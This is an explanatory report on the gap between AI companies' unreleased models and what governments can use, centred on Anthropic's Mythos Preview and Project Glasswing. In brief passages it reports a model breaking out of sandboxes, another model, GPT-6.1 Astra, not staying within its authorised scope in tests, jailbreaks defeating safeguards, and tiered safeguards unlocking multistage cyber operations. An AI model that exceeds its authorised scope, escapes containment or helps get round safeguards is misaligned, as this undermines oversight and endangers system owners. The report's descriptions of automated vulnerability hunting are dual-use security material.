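# The secret model gap: AI capabilities that companies hold and governments cannot use

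## What the gap is

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic had spent the previous few weeks using the model to look for security flaws in software. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme of the same name, Anthropic gave access to organisations it chose, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similarly powerful tool. It named twelve launch partners, including itself, and none was a government body.

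In this case, a private company had a new tool for defending computer networks, which is part of national defence, and decided who else could have it. The *secret model gap* is the difference between what a company's best model can do and what a given government can use or knows about. The gap may be narrow for the United States and wide for a small ally. An intelligence agency may also have a model that the office protecting hospitals in the same government lacks.

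This definition counts everything the government can use, whoever made it. If a rival company sells an equally good model, the gap is small however tightly the first company guards its own. This is one reason the size of the gap in April is uncertain. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay published that month on Schneier on Security by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, points out that the security company Aisle had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. Finding a flaw again after someone has described it is presumably easier than finding it first, so this may narrow the gap less than it seems to. The essay also notes that Anthropic had not published how often its model raised false alarms, so outsiders could not judge how representative the successes were.

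A participant in *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought the US government very unlikely to have secret models stronger than any company's, although some people believe it does. The participant argued that a government could not hide the spending, the data centres or the chip factories, and would struggle to find the staff, though it might still lead in narrow military applications. This is only a forum opinion, but the point about visible construction is fair.

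### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

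The partners could use the model defensively, to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage attacks on their own systems. They would share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic committed to reporting publicly within 90 days. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks before the announcement. On the day it was announced, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

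The programme grew quickly. On 2 June, in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, and required each to meet its security standards before it got access. On 6 October, in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it merged Glasswing into a wider scheme for vetted security professionals. That scheme has three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out:

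- Defense Access covers the investigation of break-ins and the analysis of malicious software and flaws.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, which means simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, telephone networks and government administrative networks, and Glasswing's members moved into it.

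Schneier and Lie objected in April that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about whose systems to defend first. By October, decisions about the top tier of access were no longer entirely unilateral, because Anthropic was reviewing each applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government.

### Flaws, exploits and safeguards

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so any company that builds a better programming model may also get a better hacking model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months.

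A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A *zero-day vulnerability* is one that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no *patch*, or repair, exists. An *exploit* is a working method of using a flaw to break into a system or disrupt it. One of Anthropic's examples was a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. The exploit crashed a machine by connecting to it in a particular way. In another case, the model found several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

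Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who patched them. For many other flaws that still had no patch, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company had the description in April.

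*Safeguards* are the refusal training and filters that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. They can almost completely change what a user gets out of a model. Help Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model, ten exercises in planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. The ordinary public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the Defense Access settings, 46 attempts were blocked at some point and four succeeded. Under the Red Team Access settings, no attempts were blocked and the model completed 34 of the 50. Anthropic ran the test itself, but the differences are large. A government office with access to a model may therefore be able to use very little of what the model can do.

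Safeguards also fail when users *jailbreak* a model, which they can sometimes do by phrasing a request in a way that gets past its restrictions. On 12 June, after a demonstration of a jailbreak, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models to foreign persons. The company cut off every user until the department relented later that month.

### The Anthropic models

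Those two models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Fable and a Mythos with the same number share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it, while Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricts who can use it.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Project Glasswing members |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | The public |
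| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Project Glasswing members at first |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | The public |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Vetted partners |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | The public |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Organisations that Anthropic has verified |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the June release came, less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind. On 2 June the company still wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic deliberately made the model's filters cautious, and according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* they passed requests on some topics to an older and weaker model,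 Opus 4.8.

The September pair followed the same pattern (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), as did the November pair (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Four government bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, has reason both to exploit security flaws and to fix them, because a flaw that opens an enemy's network may also exist in US networks. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* notes that agencies are known to stockpile exploits. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told the outlet to expect "a real equity conversation", meaning an argument over whether to use a newly found flaw or repair it.

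The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles the defensive half of this work. It protects US civilian government networks and advises the operators of infrastructure such as power and water.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. In 2025 it was already examining companies' models for national security risks before release, by voluntary arrangement. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, was one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

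A government can test a model without being able to use it. CAISI could spend a month measuring how well a model finds flaws while CISA had no way to run the same model on any government system. The government would learn a good deal about the model, but its systems would be no better defended.

### Three forms of the gap

**The government does not know that the model exists.** *Under the Radar*, by the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, is mainly concerned with this case. Its example is the export controls of June 2026. A reportedly leaked version of the Commerce Department's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors. The institute cites reports that a successor finished training later that month, outside the controls. It also mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released a model, and says the government has no visibility into it at all. Such claims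 are hard to check because outsiders cannot easily tell what officials have heard in private. The institute concedes that Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary government testing, provides for some coordination over models still in development.

**The government knows of the model but cannot use it.** Much of the US government was in this position in April. Anthropic had briefed senior officials, including some at CISA and CAISI, on what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defence. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One that NSA analysts were "casually chatting" about the release. Anthropic's choice of partners was one obstacle to using the model, and the government's own decisions were another. After the company refused earlier in the year to lift its restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Defense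 Department designated it a supply chain risk and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its tools. The government can therefore be partly responsible for a gap of this form, and a law that forced companies to disclose their models would not close it.

**The government can use the model, but only later or in a restricted version.** On 30 November 2026 Anthropic first offered a Mythos model in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud built for sensitive US government work. Anthropic opened it to security teams that pass the company's vetting (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). Agencies may have reached Mythos models earlier by other routes. An agency that had to wait for the GovCloud offering waited almost eight months from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Measured from the release of Mythos 5.2, the version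 offered, the delay was only three weeks.

The *internal lead* is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its first availability to anyone outside. The *access lag* is the further time until a particular government body can use it. The three weeks are an access lag for Mythos 5.2 by one route, and they exclude however long Anthropic's staff had been using the model before 9 November.

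Governments can face a gap even when they get a model without delay, if the version they get is restricted. Any government office could in principle have used Fable 5.2 on the day it came out, but its filters block penetration testing and the writing of exploits.

### Other names for the gap

"Secret model gap" is not a settled term, and strictly it fits only the first of these cases. In April, the public knew that Mythos Preview existed but could not use it.

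Other writers have named different parts of the same situation. The America First Policy Institute uses *undisclosed models* for working models that only a company's staff know about and can use. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) uses *hidden frontier* more broadly, for all systems inside companies that are well ahead of what the public can use, including some the public has heard of. Its opening example is an OpenAI model whose gold-medal-level result in a mathematics competition was already public, although the model would not be released for months.

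*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own model for its own work, which can continue long after the model goes on sale. Fortune (2026) noted in August that people had called it a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI. Rules that take effect when a company releases a model do not cover the months before release, when only its own engineers use it.

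## How a model stays inside a company, and how far ahead it is

An AI company's staff can use a new model long before its customers can. Outsiders know very little about how companies use unreleased models, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The evidence is mostly a few dates that companies have published and the guesses of well-connected observers.

### From training to release

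Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and code. This produces a capable but unpolished model that normally only the company's staff, and anyone who hears the rumours, know about. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. A rival's engineers may therefore hear of a new model before any government office does.

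Staff may start using the model while other teams are still working on it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, the company began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, after reviewing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). Notes on the card by hugobowne describe a 24-hour review, the first that Anthropic had carried out before letting its staff use a model. The public learned the date six weeks later, when Anthropic published the card.

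The model then needs weeks of further work. According to the America First Policy Institute, engineers train it to refuse harmful requests, improve it on important tasks and build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run. The company also tests it for dangerous capabilities. This is often a government's first chance to learn of the model, because companies may let testing bodies such as CAISI examine it or may brief officials directly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI briefed senior US officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before releasing its first reasoning model. Apart from some limited disclosure duties, the company largely decides whether officials hear anything at this stage.

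In August 2026 the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary arrangement for government review of frontier models. The government may now learn about models earlier than it did before. The administration did not plan to make the terms public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

A doctoral student interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller, cheaper models *distilled* from it, meaning trained on its outputs. Customers would see only the smaller models and would have to guess how good the large one was.

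Before general release, a company may offer the model to a limited group of partners. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI text generator, to be initially withheld from all public use. The partners can then measure the model's abilities themselves, while everyone else depends on what the partners and the company publish.

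OpenAI took a similar route with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, partly because the government asked it to. In a 26 June announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the company said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the US government and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Officials knew about the model early, and their request delayed access for everyone outside that group.

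Outsiders may also gain access to a model that is restricted to a list of partners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* mentions reports that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models. After general release, anyone can test the model, but only with its public safeguards on. By then, the company's staff may already be using its successor.

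### Reasons to hold a model back

Safety work can delay a model's release. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview for safety reasons.

The second reason is that serving customers uses chips the company could use for its own experiments. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If that were generally true, selling access to such a model would look like a poor use of the chips.

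The benefit to research seems to have been much smaller in early 2026. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guessed that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to run. These are one observer's guesses, and some of the speed-up comes from models that rivals can also buy. Still, the estimates suggest that private research use was a moderate advantage at the time. Some companies also keep tools they never intend to sell. AI Frontiers gives the example of Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data for its own engineers.

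Companies also fear that rivals will copy their models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described the method in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026. A developer opens fraudulent accounts, sends the target model huge numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February of doing this with thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Keeping a model internal is a good defence against this kind of copying because rivals cannot send it questions, but it does less against a thief who breaks into the company.

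Fear of the government may be another motive. In June, after the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Axios speculated that the best American companies might become wary of showing off their strongest models. If controls apply only to models that a company has announced, it has an incentive to announce fewer of them.

Delaying a release for safety can also widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, points out that a company that postpones a release usually keeps using the model internally to build the next one. Its staff then gain access to more capable models while outsiders' access stays the same. The gap stays small only if the company also slows its internal use and development.

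### Pressures to release

A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, financial pressure was the most common argument for expecting public release, appearing in 10 of the 25 transcripts. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing sales. Four transcripts contained a related argument, that an AI company knows little about most other industries and so may earn more by selling the model to people who know those industries than by trying to exploit it alone.

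Competition also pushes companies to release models sooner. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and they doubt that the company could still hold back a leading model for that long. They expect delays to shrink while the race stays close. If one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its models were speeding up its research, it could keep them to itself for longer. Competition is therefore one of the main things keeping this gap narrow, though many people worry about its effect on AI safety.

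It can be hard for a company to know how far ahead it is. According to the Washington Times, OpenAI told officials in its briefing that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then surprised many national security officials in early 2025 with a model that matched American ones and apparently cost less.

Secrets also get out by accident. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staffer of the US Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's xAI. Some of the interviewed researchers doubted that any company could keep a lead for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal and other teams make the same discoveries.

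Government intervention came up in seven transcripts as a reason companies might not keep such models to themselves. One researcher at a leading company predicted that the FBI would raid a company that tried. This reason differs from the commercial ones because a government that forced its way in might take access for itself and leave the public without any.

### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The team found fifteen of the 25 by searching the literature and conference workshops, and the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

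Twenty of the researchers gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government action. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the broader statement that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The first set of answers is the better guide to what the researchers thought about release.

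The most common argument for secrecy, in 12 transcripts, was that release would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10, and worries about the capability spreading in 6.

The sample was small and far from random, and people who study self-improving AI may be unusually ready to imagine secret models. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers into them. More importantly for governments, participants who spoke of internal deployment generally meant keeping a model from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. The result is therefore a forecast that customers will lose access, and is much weaker evidence of whether the NSA would.

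### Known cases

Seven cases have at least one reasonably firm date. The dates for GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, come from Buck and Anders. The dates for o1's successor, o3, come from the America First Policy Institute. The two latest cases come from news reports. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web.

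| Model | Earliest date inside the company | Public learns of it | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| o1 | By November 2023, under the name Q* | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| o3 | Unknown | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Unknown | By August 2025 | Not by 28 August 2025 |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first internal use) | 7 April 2026 | None, but the comparable Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 |
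| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | By 28 September 2026 | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |
| OpenAI's model behind the manuscripts | Unknown | September 2026 | Not by 6 October 2026 |

These delays are hard to compare because they start at different points. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining and include the work of preparing it for customers. The ten months for o1 run from the first sign of the project, when the model was presumably weaker than the one OpenAI eventually sold. The four months for o3 run from its announcement, so OpenAI's staff must have had it for longer.

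Mythos Preview is the only case here with a published date of first internal use. Anthropic announced it 42 days later, but many partners had already had it for several weeks by then, so Anthropic alone had the model for well under six weeks. Ordinary users waited 105 days, until Fable 5, for a model of that level. A company can therefore have a model only weeks before a bank on its partner list, but months before a government office that is not on the list.

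The manuscripts are a different case. Outsiders could read the model's output and check many of the proofs by computer, but they could not put their own questions to it. They could therefore learn about its best results but almost nothing about its failures or its skill at anything else. Even the olympiad model's identity is unclear. AI Frontiers treats it as separate from GPT-5, while Field and colleagues call it a version of GPT-5.

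The table also leaves out every model that has stayed secret, so it cannot show how long the longest delays are. Companies' own assurances are a poor substitute. In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). OpenAI already had the project that became o1, which was much better than earlier models in some areas. She may have been right about most of what the company had, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked.

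### What a delay means in capability

A delay matters more when models improve quickly. The research organisation METR measures progress by *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose this length doubles every *d* months, and that outsiders get each model *g* months after the company's staff. The best model outside is then as good as the best model inside was *g* months ago. Over those *g* months the task length has doubled *g*/*d* times, so the staff's model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

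2^(*g*/*d*).

With *d* = 4, a two-month delay gives 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. If the outsider's model can handle a ten-hour task, the staff's can handle one of about fourteen hours.

The choice of *d* makes a large difference. In August 2025, AI Frontiers gave METR's doubling time as roughly seven months. The full title of the post *METR Time Horizons* gives growth of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

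| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

These numbers are only an illustration, because task length doesn't directly measure skill at breaking into computers. A model that can handle tasks 1.4 times as long will not necessarily find 1.4 times as many exploits. A model might double its time horizon without finding a new flaw in a well-defended program, or a small improvement might let it complete the last step of an attack that had always failed. Redwood Research also warns that the time-horizon measurement increasingly depends on which tasks the testers choose.

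Growth is uneven too. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's scores on many tests as a "striking leap", and during such a leap a smooth curve will understate what an outsider is missing. *METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by having them practise tasks and rewarding success, was growing very quickly in those years and probably could not keep up that pace for much longer.

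Whatever the exact numbers, the formula implies that if AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time *d* falls and a constant delay leaves outsiders further and further behind. If task length doubled every two months, even a two-month delay would give a company's staff models that can handle tasks twice as long as the public's models can.

### Is two months about right?

The America First Policy Institute estimates that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It gives no calculation for this figure.

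The most comparable estimate is from Buck and Anders. Buck guessed that working inside an AI company was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median. But he was estimating the value of private information to a well-connected safety researcher, including information about office politics and training methods. He thought staff no longer learned about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies now released models soon after finishing them. His estimate is therefore weak support for a two-month lead in capability, and his reasoning counts slightly against it.

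Redwood Research's guesses for the start of April 2026 allow a more direct test. They use a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Redwood Research put the best public models at a bit over one hour and the best internal ones at a bit below two. The internal horizon is therefore less than twice the public one, and with a doubling every four months, the lead is less than four months. If the public figure were 75 minutes and the internal one 106, the ratio would be 1.4 and the lead two months. The institute's estimate is consistent with these figures, but so is a lead of three months. Redwood Research's figures are also guesses, made before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

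The dates for Mythos Preview suggest that the gap was longer for the public than for Anthropic's early partners. After the model's first internal use, the public waited three and a half months for a comparable model, which is a factor of about 1.8 at the four-month doubling time. The early partners probably waited less than two months. A rival's model could have shortened the public's wait, if it was good enough.

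Two months seems a reasonable rough estimate of the gap across the industry in early 2026, but too low for ordinary users during the Mythos episode. The institute thought the gap was probably widening because companies were restricting some models to trusted partners.

Many governments are further behind than this because they cannot count on American companies' best models even after release. They might fall back on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October. If company staff were a further two months ahead of the public closed models, a government relying on open-weight models would be about six months behind the staff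 overall and eight or nine in cyber. This assumes that the two-month lead also applied to cyber and lasted into the autumn, and nobody has shown either.

### Could the US government secretly have better models?

A secret US government model better than any company's would require a lot of hardware. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *My picture of the present in AI* estimated what a model like Mythos might need. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drawing 300 megawatts, can perform at most roughly 4 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that rate, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in three months, close to Redwood Research's guess of 10^27 for training Mythos.

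That covers only the final training run. The commenter put each leading company's total computing capacity at one to two gigawatts in late 2025, so such a run would take between 15% and 30% of it. Companies use the rest to serve customers and to run experiments from which they learn how to train the next model. A secret programme would need to run its own experiments or use the companies' methods.

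Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Export controls wouldn't restrict an American agency, but it would have to buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else. It might hide an order inside a contractor's data centre, so the absence of a known government site proves little. But the order would be large enough for chip suppliers and power companies to notice, and the contractor's staff would also have to keep it secret.

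Staff would be harder still to find. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 America First Policy Institute paper by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, says the government has for years been "dangerously behind on AI". It blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that require staff to sell investments, all of which make it hard to compete with industry for talent. The paper describes the government in general, and a small classified team might escape some of these rules. But the team would still be recruiting from the few hundred or few thousand people who know how to build such models, and people would talk if they disappeared from the companies.

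The government's behaviour also suggests that it depends on the companies. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary process for agencies to get models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This is only mild evidence, since a government with better models would still want to know what private companies were about to release.

A government is very unlikely to have a secret model ahead of the whole industry. An agency is much more likely to have a company's model with fewer safeguards than the public version, or one that it has adapted to a narrow task. Such a model, combined with an intelligence agency's own exploits and knowledge of foreign networks, could be more useful for breaking into computers than a newer model used by the company that made it.

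## What a vulnerability-finding model gives its holder

A model like Mythos Preview gives its holder a great deal of skilled security work at a low price. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look for a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Few people can do this themselves. The model's value depends on how many of its findings are genuine and how quickly anyone can act on them.

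### How the search works

Anthropic's team put a program and its source code in a *container*, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that handles data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. The team then started many copies of the model on different files so that they would not all find the same flaw.

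Each copy of the model reads the code and guesses where something might go wrong, for instance where a programmer assumed that a number would never get very large. It runs the program to test the guess, and often revises the guess and tries again. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration and instructions for reproducing it. Another copy judges whether the reported flaw is real and serious, which removes flaws that are technically valid but would affect hardly anyone.

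The testing step matters because language models can produce convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. A standard tool detects these errors very reliably. The team sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that the earlier model Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Errors in a program's logic, such as a rule that lets the wrong person read a file, are harder to confirm because the program is running exactly as written.

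One automatic way programmers already had of finding flaws was *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, because it could read the code and work out which unusual input would trigger the flaw. The flaw was not critical, and Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit.

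Luck also plays a part. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000, and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen others. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Suppose that each run has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

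1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand runs will find it about 63% of the time, and three thousand runs about 95% of the time. At roughly $20 a run, the first search costs $20,000 and the second $60,000. Two organisations with the same model and the same code can therefore end up with different lists of flaws. A government that gets the model late can't assume that it will find everything the company found.

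### Confirming and patching

After a model finds a flaw, people still do most of the work. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce flaws, judge their severity and write reports for the software's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. Maintainers, who are often volunteers if the software is open-source, must then write and release a fix that doesn't break anything else, and users must install it. Models can help by sorting reports and drafting patches, but the human work still limits how quickly flaws are fixed.

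By late May, the maintainers were taking two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

The November figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard posted on the security site Openwall (2026), and the May figure for candidates comes from Anthropic's 22 May update.

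| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a *candidate* as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it. Over these 164 days, the models produced about 91 new candidates a day, while maintainers patched about three. Maintainers made some progress on the flaws reported to them, raising the share with a patch from 6% to 12%.

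By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%). Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports that had gone through this review and another 3,225 without the same check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for direct reports. That left about 4,100 confirmed findings that had not reached maintainers through the review process. Some are duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. The company therefore has a list of weaknesses in widely used software that the software's maintainers have not seen.

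Members of Project Glasswing found far more in their own systems. They reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's open-source scans added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches released so far. These totals are rough because, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders Through Cyber* (2026) notes, they rest on only 33 survey reports and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check that.

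An organisation can patch faster when it owns the code. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They were this fast mostly because they did not have to wait for volunteers to fix the code. A government agency could do the same with software it wrote itself, but it would have to wait for the maker to patch anything else.

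Releasing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test on Firefox and Windows flaws that had become public in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, a task that had previously taken weeks. If attackers had such a model, an office that installed updates once a month could be exposed for most of the month.

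In August, Anthropic committed $35 million of credits to a fund for open-source security, with grants for patching flaws in widely used projects and for automating that work (TNW, 2026).

### What the tests measured

In the best-known comparison between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested how often each model could turn a set of Firefox flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had patched them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

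The number 181 counts successful attempts, not different flaws. The models also started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the test measured how well they wrote exploits, not how well they found flaws. The test ran without the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that keeps code in one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic wrote that Firefox's other defences would have stopped its earlier Opus 4.6 exploits. In a separate case, Mythos Preview escaped a browser's sandbox by chaining four flaws together, so the barrier doesn't always stop it. Still, we can't infer much from the Firefox result about how often the model could break into an ordinary user's computer.

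Another of Anthropic's tests required the model to find the flaws as well. It covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded crashes from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control over what the program does next. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

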